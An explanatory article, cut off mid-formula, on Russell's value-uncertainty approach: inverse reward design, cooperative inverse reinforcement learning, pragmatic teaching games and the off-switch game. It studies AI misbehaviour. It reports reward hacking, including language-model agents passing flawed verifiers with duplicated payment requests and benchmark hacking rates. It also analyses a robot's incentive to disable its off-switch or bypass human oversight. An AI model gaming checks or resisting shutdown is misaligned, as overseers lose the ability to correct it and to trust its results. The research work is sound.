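# Value uncertainty and inverse reward design as approaches to provably beneficial AI

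## From fixed objectives to uncertain ones

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers fix in advance. A system built on value uncertainty instead holds a probability distribution over the objectives people might have, and treats people's behavior as evidence about which is right. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of this approach. Since 2016 he and his colleagues have developed it in a series of mathematical models, with the stated aim of "provably beneficial" AI. One branch of the work, inverse reward design, treats the objective an engineer writes down for a machine as evidence about what the engineer wants.

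The worry behind the approach is much older. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He was especially concerned with machines too fast for anyone to interrupt, and wrote that whoever starts one had better be sure that it has the purpose people really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

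### Agents that maximise a given reward

In AI research, the purpose usually takes the form of a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states of the world or to courses of action. An agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, tries to maximize the total of these numbers. The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. Some models add up rewards until a fixed last step, while others run forever and give later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite.

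*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Suppose the floor is either clean or dirty, and the robot can suck up dirt, dump out the dirt it holds, or wait. The floor starts dirty, the robot has ten steps, and its designer awards one point each time it sucks up dirt. A robot that cleans once and then waits earns one point. A robot that alternates between cleaning and dumping earns five, the most possible in ten steps, so this is the optimal policy. But the designer wanted a clean floor. If the designer instead awarded one point for each step that ends with the floor clean, the waiting robot would score ten and the dumping robot five.

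The designer's rule here is a proxy reward, while the true reward is the rule that would have expressed what the designer wanted. The robot plans faultlessly, but the proxy contains a misspecification, which is the designer's error.

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a proxy goes wrong. A negative side effect occurs when the designer leaves something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot drives in. King Midas made the same mistake when he forgot to exempt his food and his family. In reward hacking, the agent finds a way to score that defeats the purpose of the score. Examples include the dumping vacuum cleaner and a boat in a racing game that circled in place to collect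 points instead of trying to win. The distinction is not sharp. In both cases, the proxy and the true reward agree in the situations the designer had in mind but differ elsewhere.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks in software on people's behalf, fail in both ways. Developers train many of them using automatic tests, so passing the tests is the proxy. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined the tests of AppWorld, a collection of simulated everyday apps. One task is to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich altered a correct run of three requests by adding a duplicate of one of them. The run still passed because the tests check for each expected request but don't count the total. Three published training methods that use these tests would give the altered run full reward. Abrich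 added the duplicate by hand, so the result doesn't estimate how often agents make this error. However, 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline records included the same payment-request call twice.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured reward hacking rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui found that nearly every model tried to find an existing fix for hard programming problems when it was supposed to work one out. Most recorded examples of reward hacking are harmless, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) acknowledges, but Russell is concerned with more capable machines. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he argues that a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, even without a survival instinct, because it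 cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

### Working out a reward from behaviour

If people are bad at writing rewards down, a machine might infer them from what people do. Russell introduced this problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in the 1998 paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. IRL means inferring the reward an actor is pursuing from its behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which means finding good behaviour for a given reward. For example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee learns something about how much the owner values coffee.

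Behaviour alone never identifies a person's reward function, because a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to select one candidate. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept all the candidates and gave each a probability. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

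The multiplication calls for a human model, an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want. Perfect rationality is a poor choice. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move: a machine that took the player for perfectly rational might well conclude that the player wanted to lose. The usual alternative is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely and costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

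P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. With two options and β = 1, a person picks the worse option 27% of the time if it is worth one point less and 5% of the time if it is worth three points less.

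The observer learns faster when it assumes a higher β. Suppose someone prefers either coffee or tea by one point, and the observer starts out considering both equally likely. With β = 1, seeing the person choose coffee once raises the probability that they prefer it to 73%, and seeing them choose it three times in a row raises it to 95%. With β = 3, the observer would reach 95% after one choice, but it would be overconfident if the person's choices were less reliable than that β implies. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference.

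The formula has a principled justification, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out. If all we know is that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution describes those choices without assuming anything else about them. But people also err systematically. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that where the formula fails to explain behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot be used to infer the right reward from behaviour alone. The formula also does not describe someone who is still learning or exploring, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, though that paper still uses it as one of its basic models.

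A partially observable MDP (POMDP) combines inference and action, because the agent cannot see part of the state and must act on its beliefs about it. Russell suggested in *Uncertain Learning Agents* that partial observability is perhaps the main reason intelligent agents need memory. The hidden part of the state might be which room a robot is in or what an assistant's user wants. If it is the true reward, the assistant's belief is its posterior over rewards, and asking a question or watching the user is an action that improves that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat their cooperative version of IRL this way. In this original assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward that only the human knows at the start. The human cannot simply program the reward in, because they know it only in a restricted sense, much as English speakers can tell "cat" from "cut" without being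 able to write down the acoustic rule.

### Three principles and a promise of proof

Russell had worked on IRL for well over a decade before it became a proposal about AI safety. As he told Quanta Magazine, the change came in 2014, on a sabbatical in Paris, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense to improve the overall quality of human experience. That left open how a machine would know what improves it. A few months later, in conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the German foreign ministry, he saw an answer: a machine that is uncertain about human preferences could use some form of IRL to learn more. His 2017 essay set out three principles, and his book *Human Compatible* (2019) gave them the form in which people now cite them:

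1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The 2017 version used "values" where the book uses "preferences". It also spelled out that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate wish to protect itself, and that it may never become completely certain what people want. The machine does not adopt the preferences it observes. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee should bring the owner coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

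The behaviour that Russell's third principle treats as evidence includes inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures, as well as choices. Even a reward signal is evidence on this view. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine maximises the signal itself, so it could do well by manipulating the person who sends it. Russell argues that if the signal only carries information about the true reward, a machine that tampers with it merely corrupts its own source of information. Inverse reward design starts by treating a designer's reward function as the same kind of evidence.

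The 2016 paper on assistance games already ends with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", and Russell used "provably beneficial" in the title of his essay the next year. To prove that a machine is beneficial in this sense, a researcher defines a decision problem involving a person and the machine, states assumptions about both, and proves a theorem that the person can expect to do at least as well with the machine as without it. The off-switch theorem, which shows that an uncertain assistant has a reason to leave its off-switch working, is a result of this kind.

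In 2017, Russell claimed that in "simple cases", under assumptions he called "reasonable (if not strictly true)", a person's expected reward is higher with the machine available, whatever the person's actual reward function. By 2022 he put it more carefully, saying that the machine's value to people is not negative, given certain assumptions about the bias and support of its prior. The support is the set of reward functions that the prior treats as possible. It matters because Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities, so a true reward function that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the person does.

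A theorem of this kind holds for every person and machine that fits its assumptions, and critics of the word "provably" have asked how many real ones do. The simplest models contain one person, whose preferences do not change. Russell lists changing preferences and conflicts between different people's interests among the open problems. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell's group had greatly clarified the problem and helped to specify the behaviour researchers are aiming for. He was praising the specification, which can be valuable well before anyone knows how to build a machine that meets it.

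### When uncertainty makes no difference

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself change how a machine behaves. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent that maximizes expected reward, and will learn nothing more about the reward, can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average reward function and do just as well.

A policy's value, meaning its expected total reward, is a weighted sum of the rewards of individual states, where each state's weight reflects how often and how soon the policy reaches it. These weights depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward function. Averaging a policy's value over all the candidate reward functions therefore gives its value under the average reward function. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest average value is also the best policy for the average reward function.

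Suppose the vacuum robot finds the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle on the floor. It considers it equally likely that the owner wants the pieces gone, which would make clearing them worth 6 points, and that the owner is halfway through the puzzle, which would make clearing them worth −4. Leaving them is worth 0. The average value of clearing is 1, so if the robot cannot find out more, it clears the pieces away, just as it would if it were certain that clearing was worth 1.

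Now suppose the robot can ask whether to clear the pieces, but loses 1 point for asking. Half the time it learns that it should clear them and nets 5 points. The other half, it learns that it should leave them and loses only the 1 point. Asking averages 2 points, more than the 1 point it expects from clearing without asking, so it asks. A robot certain that clearing was worth 1 point would never ask. If the robot can't ask but plans in a risk-averse way, it looks for an action that does tolerably well under every plausible reward. Clearing might lose 4 points and leaving loses nothing, so it leaves the puzzle alone.

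Russell suggests that this equivalence may be one reason AI researchers neglected uncertainty about rewards for so long, even though they spent decades studying uncertainty about everything else. In the decision problems they usually studied, no further information about the reward ever arrived, so an uncertain reward could be replaced by its average from the start. In an assistance game, the human's actions keep providing such information. The robot in the inverse reward design experiments, however, has only the designer's proxy reward to go on and cannot ask anyone when it reaches the lava. Planning for the average reward would have discarded the uncertainty that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had computed, so they made the robot risk-averse.

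## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the office-supplies game

In ordinary IRL, the machine watches a person who acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that this leaves out most of what people do when they teach. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore treats the person and the machine as players in one game with a shared reward.

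Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had a forerunner in hidden-goal MDPs, which Fern and colleagues described in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). In these, a person's goal is a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. Their model treats the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the hidden goal but made the person a player, who can change her behaviour to help the assistant learn.

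### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has two players, a human H and an assistant R, and the following parts:

- S, a set of world states, which both players see
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to each player
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters θ
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive
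- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior over the first state and the reward parameter
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight

The game begins with an initial state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. The human sees both, while the assistant sees only the state. At every step the players choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. θ never changes. The assistant's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far but not on past rewards, so it cannot infer θ from the rewards.

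The rules of a CIRL game don't require the human to teach or the assistant to learn. Both do so when it increases their shared reward, since an assistant that knows more about θ can obtain more of it. Economists study a related problem in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has separate goals. In a CIRL game, the players have the same goal and differ only in what they know.

A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper found it strange that both players know a prior distribution P₀ over θ, since a person simply has preferences and does not draw them at random. The reviewer suggested reading P₀ as the assistant's initial belief. On that reading, an optimal pair of policies does best on average over the people the assistant thinks it might meet, but it may do badly for the person it actually meets.

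### Why the assistant need only remember a belief

Planning for two players with different information is usually very hard, because each has to reason about what the other may have seen. Computing time for the general problem, a decentralized POMDP, can grow doubly exponentially. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule with one action for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a human who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The coordinator might tell her to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she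 wants soup, and tell the assistant to prepare bread in either case. When she reaches for the tomatoes, the coordinator learns that she wants soup.

The coordinator is a single agent that sees only part of the state, so its problem is a POMDP. The paper's first theorem states that every CIRL game has such a POMDP, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that for any pair of policies in the game the coordinator has a policy that earns as much reward. An agent in a POMDP can act just as well using its current belief about the hidden state as using its whole history. Here the players can see the world state and only θ is hidden, so the assistant can choose its actions using just the current world state and its belief about θ.

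The proof of this theorem has the assistant simulate the coordinator, whose actions include a rule for the human. Another reviewer thought the proof wrong or unclear for this reason, but the assistant can work out which rule the human is following without following it, so the step holds as long as both players compute the same coordinator's policy. The drawback of the reduction is the number of rules. A cook with four options and two possible recipes has 16 rules to choose from, and with ten recipes she has more than a million. Malik and colleagues avoided listing them by calculating the human's choice from her own interests, which also let them replace the perfectly rational human with a Boltzmann-rational one.

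### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study how a person should demonstrate what they want. In their main example, a human and an assistant make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The assistant initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

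Once the human has moved, the assistant will learn nothing more about θ, so it can plan for the average θ in its posterior, as in the jigsaw example. The best choice is 90 paperclips if that average is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

An expert demonstrator in IRL makes whatever has the highest immediate value: two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so the assistant makes 90 staples.

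Now suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the assistant's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each item instead, hers are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. The assistant takes this as a sign of indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the total is 51.

Choosing one of each as a signal is best only for people who are close to indifferent. At θ = 0.4, it would still lead to a total of 51, but two staples would lead to 55.2. In general, two staples lead to 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, one of each also beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. If the human follows these thresholds, the assistant has no reason to change its replies, because the average θ is still 0.5 after one of each and is about 0.22 after two staples. Neither player can gain by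 changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

This proves the paper's third theorem, that in some games a human whose assistant expects expert demonstrations does best by giving a different kind. The theorem matters to anyone who builds systems on IRL because users who understand such a system have a reason to break the assumption it relies on.

The gain from teaching in this game is small, however. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert demonstrator and her assistant earn 69, and the teaching pair earns about 69.27. An assistant that knew θ from the start would bring the total to about 69.28. Teaching recovers nearly all of the loss from the assistant's ignorance, but that loss is only about 0.28.

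In this example, the result depends on the two players having different options. If the assistant could make 100 of one item or 50 of each, which are the human's own options multiplied by 50, a mixed batch would never beat 100 of the preferred item. The assistant could then learn everything it needed from the expert demonstration.

### Teaching on a grid

The paper's experiment shows that the human and the robot do not always need different options. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then restarts from a random cell and acts by itself, using the same moves. The reward varies smoothly around either 3 or 10 known points, and θ sets how good or bad it is to be near each one.

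An expert demonstrator heads for the cell with the highest reward and stays there, from which the robot learns where the best place is but little else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this with an instructive demonstrator that chooses the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point and φ_θ is the same measure for the behaviour that the robot would expect from someone with reward θ. The first term is the reward collected on the way. The second penalises a path that would mislead the robot, and η sets the balance between them. In the paper's illustration, the instructive path visits both areas of high reward.

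The researchers tried 500 random rewards with each number of points. The instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true one. The robot's estimates were also more accurate on two other measures. It did best when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path.

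The demonstrator in these experiments knew how the robot would draw its conclusions, and no people took part. One reviewer complained about the lack of real data. Another asked whether the advantage came from allowing only one demonstration. That is plausible, since an expert starting from several cells would show the robot more of the grid.

### Learning and acting together

The office and grid games both separate learning from acting, as does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward function to people's judgments of a model's outputs, then train the model to maximize that reward. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance games are better than learning a reward first, because in an assistance game a single policy both learns and acts. That policy can take into account what it may learn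 later when choosing an action.

The cooking game shows the benefit of acting while still uncertain about the reward. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A system that had to settle the reward before acting would either wait or commit to the more likely recipe. Malik and colleagues describe a plan in which the assistant prepares meat at once, since both recipes need it, and then adds more bread or more tomatoes, depending on which the human has meanwhile prepared. A planner with one fixed reward would have no use for such a plan. The same calculation also produces clarifying questions, such as whether to clear away the jigsaw.

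*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the argument to code-completion tools. These tools predict what the user would type, whereas a good assistant should complement the user's actions. The paper also counts the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal as an advantage over RLHF.

The argument is about what the best policy can do in each setting, but finding that policy takes far more computation in an assistance game. An assistance game also requires a more ambitious model of the human, covering how people act throughout the interaction and respond to the assistant, whereas RLHF requires an assumption about how they judge outputs.

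### Reading actions as lessons

If people adapt their behaviour to teach an assistant, it can learn more by expecting them to. Researchers describe a human who teaches this way as pedagogic, and an assistant that interprets her accordingly as pragmatic. A literal human just pursues her goal, and a literal assistant assumes that she is doing only that. The terms come from the study of language, where a listener considers why a speaker chose one phrase over another.

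*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) builds this reasoning into CIRL. The human in the model is Boltzmann-rational, but the value she assigns to an action includes its effect on the assistant's belief. The assistant uses the same formula to interpret her actions. Since her choices and the assistant's interpretations depend on each other, the method computes a pair that is mutually consistent.

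In one of their examples, a human wants soup but the assistant believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. She waits instead of adding any. A literal assistant fails to work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew the assistant was unsure, would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes and an assistant that begins with no favourite, the pairs cooked the right meal this often in simulation:

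| Human's rationality | Literal pair (IRL) | Pedagogic and pragmatic pair (CIRL) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both the human and the assistant differ between the two columns, so a designer can't learn from the table what a pragmatic assistant would achieve with people who don't teach. The simulated humans also behaved exactly as the assistant assumed.

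Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, proved that literal inference has a ceiling. In their example, two blocks stand one on top of the other. The human adds a block and then the assistant adds one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the wide shape has to start at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start in either place, so a literal assistant expects her to start at the side half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore at most doubles the odds of the wide shape. If the assistant's prior probability for the wide shape is b, its posterior cannot exceed

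2b / (1 + b)

For b below 1/3, this is less than one half. With b = 0.2, the assistant still gives the wide shape a probability of only 1/3 and puts its own block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the assistant adds a block at the side and completes the tall shape again, so she has no way to get the wide one. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because one action is right for both goals. The paper extends the result to any number of goals.

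Pragmatic reasoning removes the tie. Suppose a person wants the tall shape and expects a literal assistant that occasionally errs. They do better to start on top, because a block at the side makes the assistant more likely to add a second one there. A block at the side is therefore evidence that the person wants the wide shape. As the person approaches perfect rationality, the assistant's confidence that they want the wide shape approaches certainty, for any prior that gives that shape some chance. Lazarski and Fisac call such an assistant corrigible, meaning that the person can direct it to any of the possible goals. The usual sense of the word is broader and includes accepting shutdown.

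Their main theorem covers games they call action-separable. In these games, every goal has an action that signals it and no other, and sending the signal loses no reward compared with what the players could achieve if the assistant knew the goal. One round of reasoning then produces a pair of policies that is optimal for the whole game. The human works out how to teach a literal assistant, and the actual assistant interprets her as doing so. The theorem does not cover the office-supplies game, which has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions, and in which signalling at θ = 0.49 reduces the reward by 0.02. When b is below 1/3, the advantage of signalling shrinks exponentially as the human expects the literal assistant to be more rational, and she must be correspondingly more precise for the signal to be clear.

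*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) had already shown that a pragmatic assistant can do worse than a literal one when people act literally. In the block game with b = 0.2, a literal assistant always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic assistant is right every time if people teach. If people act literally, half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and mislead the assistant, so it is right only 60% of the time. Milli and Dragan proved that in every game with a shared reward, a pragmatic assistant with a literal human never does better than a literal assistant with a pedagogic human. The proof assumes that each assistant responds optimally to the human it expects, and that the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as the literal human does.

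They then used demonstrations from 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which could lose them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves, and the others were concerned only with their own score. The assistants had to infer which colours were dangerous. The literal assistant was more accurate with both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant for people who were trying to teach. About 30% of the people trying to teach fitted the literal model better. In a simulation of that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal assistant's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the assistant a human model that better predicted people's moves did not improve its inferences.

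Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what people do and so gives them more control, even if its human model is inaccurate. The block game supports this claim. With b = 0.2, someone who wants the wide shape never gets it from the literal assistant and always gets it from the pragmatic one, whether or not she is trying to teach it. A designer who cares most about average accuracy with untrained users would still choose the literal assistant. The case for the pragmatic one is stronger when being unable to correct the assistant is worse than an occasional misunderstanding.

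### Agreeing on what actions mean

An optimal pair of policies works only if the human and the assistant use the same pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described such a pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They wrote that programming both to follow one policy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

More than one convention would work in the office-supplies game. Suppose the assistant takes two paperclips to mean that the human wants staples, and two staples to mean that she wants paperclips. A human with θ = 0.1 should then make two paperclips, worth 0.2, to get 90 staples, worth 81. Her total of 81.2 is nearly as good as the 82.8 she would earn under the natural convention, and she could not improve on it by changing her own policy alone. But if she follows the natural convention while the assistant follows the reversed one, they earn only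 10.8. Fisac and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a human presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The blue button could be used to ask for the red object if both players understood it that way.

People often settle such cases by choosing the option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. Lazarski and Fisac use a focal point when they start from what a person would do alone. A block placed at the side then signals the shape for which that is the only sensible move. Their assistant still has to guess correctly how far the human has carried this reasoning. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler machines that people can learn to teach, which leaves the human to do more of the adapting. The players could also learn from repeated encounters. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues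 give algorithms for this and measure how far the algorithms fall short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

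## The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to let people switch it off. The paper models the situation as an assistance game with a single decision, which is simple enough to show exactly when the machine does not disable its off-switch.

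### Acting, waiting or switching off

The assistant has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Wait, which means telling the human what it proposes to do. If she allows the action, it yields U. If she presses the off-switch, the result is 0.

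Acting immediately stands for every way of bypassing human oversight, including disabling the off-switch. Both players receive the same reward, as in any assistance game.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average. An assistant that does not wait will act if the average value of U is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

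Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to cancel the subscription to a paid app that its user has not opened for months. With probability 0.8 she no longer needs the app, and cancelling is worth 10 to her. With probability 0.2 the app holds records she needs, and cancelling is worth −30. Cancelling at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the assistant waits and the user decides correctly, she allows the cancellation in the first case and stops it in the second. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so Δ is 8 − 2 = 6, the average harm she prevents.

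### Why waiting never loses with a rational human

The main theorem is that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, that is, if she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. When U is positive, waiting yields U, the same as acting and more than switching off. When U is negative, waiting yields 0, the same as switching off and more than acting. Since waiting is never worse than either alternative in either case, it cannot be worse on average. If the assistant gives some probability to benefit and some to harm, waiting is strictly better than both.

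Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value to someone who maximizes expected reward. Such a person can always ignore the information and choose as they would have without it. In the off-switch game, the assistant learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

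An assistant that is certain that cancelling is worth 2 has nothing to learn from the user. Waiting for a rational user also yields 2, so the assistant is indifferent between waiting and acting. If there is a 1% chance that she will stop the cancellation by mistake, waiting lowers the expected value by 0.02, so the assistant acts at once. The uncertain assistant's estimate also averages 2, but it waits because the user's decision gives it information.

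That decision has to depend on U. Suppose a faulty switch cuts the power 20% of the time, whatever the assistant is doing. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is less than acting. A switch that works at random averages the results of acting and switching off, so it can never beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that a human differs from a bolt of lightning in this respect, because lightning would switch the assistant off regardless of U. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to make a machine accept shutdown by adjusting its reward function, but at most it made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

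The theorem holds even for an assistant that is almost sure its action is good, but the incentive may then be tiny. If the probability that the user needs her records is one in a million, Δ is 0.00003. Any small loss from asking, or any realistic rate of human error, would outweigh it.

### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether cancelling is good or bad for her. Waiting is then worth

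0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 30 = 8 − 14ε

This is more than the 2 from acting as long as ε is below 3/7, or about 43%. The assistant can tolerate such a poor judge because it is quite unsure itself. If the probability of harm is only 0.01, acting is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2ε, so waiting pays only if ε is below about 3%. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

| Probability of harm | Best result without waiting | Waiting for a rational user | Waiting pays if the error rate is below |
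|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 (act) | 9.9 | 3% |
| 5% | 8 (act) | 9.5 | 14% |
| 20% | 2 (act) | 8 | 43% |
| 25% | 0 (act or switch off) | 7.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 (switch off) | 5 | 25% |
| 90% | 0 (switch off) | 1 | 4% |

When the assistant is indifferent between acting and switching off, any user who chooses better than chance is worth consulting. As the assistant becomes more confident in either option, the user must be more reliable to be worth consulting. An assistant that keeps learning will therefore tolerate fewer and fewer user mistakes, which is harmless only if what it has learned is correct.

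Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average benefit if it is good and h its average harm if it is bad. Let r₊ and r₋ be the probabilities that the human decides correctly in the good and bad cases. Waiting is then worth

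p · r₊ · g − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · h

and it beats acting when the harm the human prevents, (1 − p) · r₋ · h, exceeds the benefit she blocks, p · (1 − r₊) · g.

If the subscription user never blocks a good cancellation, waiting beats acting even if she misses nearly all the bad ones, because the few she catches are a pure gain. If she catches every bad one but also blocks some good ones, waiting is better only if she blocks fewer than 75% of the good ones. An assistant inclined to act therefore has a reason to bypass people who often block good actions, but not people who often allow bad ones.

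The formula also assumes that the size of the stakes does not affect how often the human errs, so these five numbers do not completely describe the game for every belief and pattern of error, contrary to what Wängberg and colleagues claim. Suppose half of the good actions are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and the human blocks half of the small ones but none of the large ones. She is right 75% of the time and the average benefit is 10, so the formula values her decisions on good actions at 7.5, when they are actually worth 9.75. For a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, the formula always undervalues waiting.

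Human error also weakens the comparison with free information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an assistant might not defer: it might not value learning, and it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives in every case, so even an assistant that ignores averages has no reason to avoid it. If the human can err, waiting is risky. For example, if the subscription user errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6 on average but leaves a 2% chance of losing 30. A very risk-averse assistant that looks only at the worst outcome would switch itself off instead, which would prevent harm but make it useless.

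### The toddler in the self-driving car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a Boltzmann-rational human, for whom π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), and assumed that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their second theorem states that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

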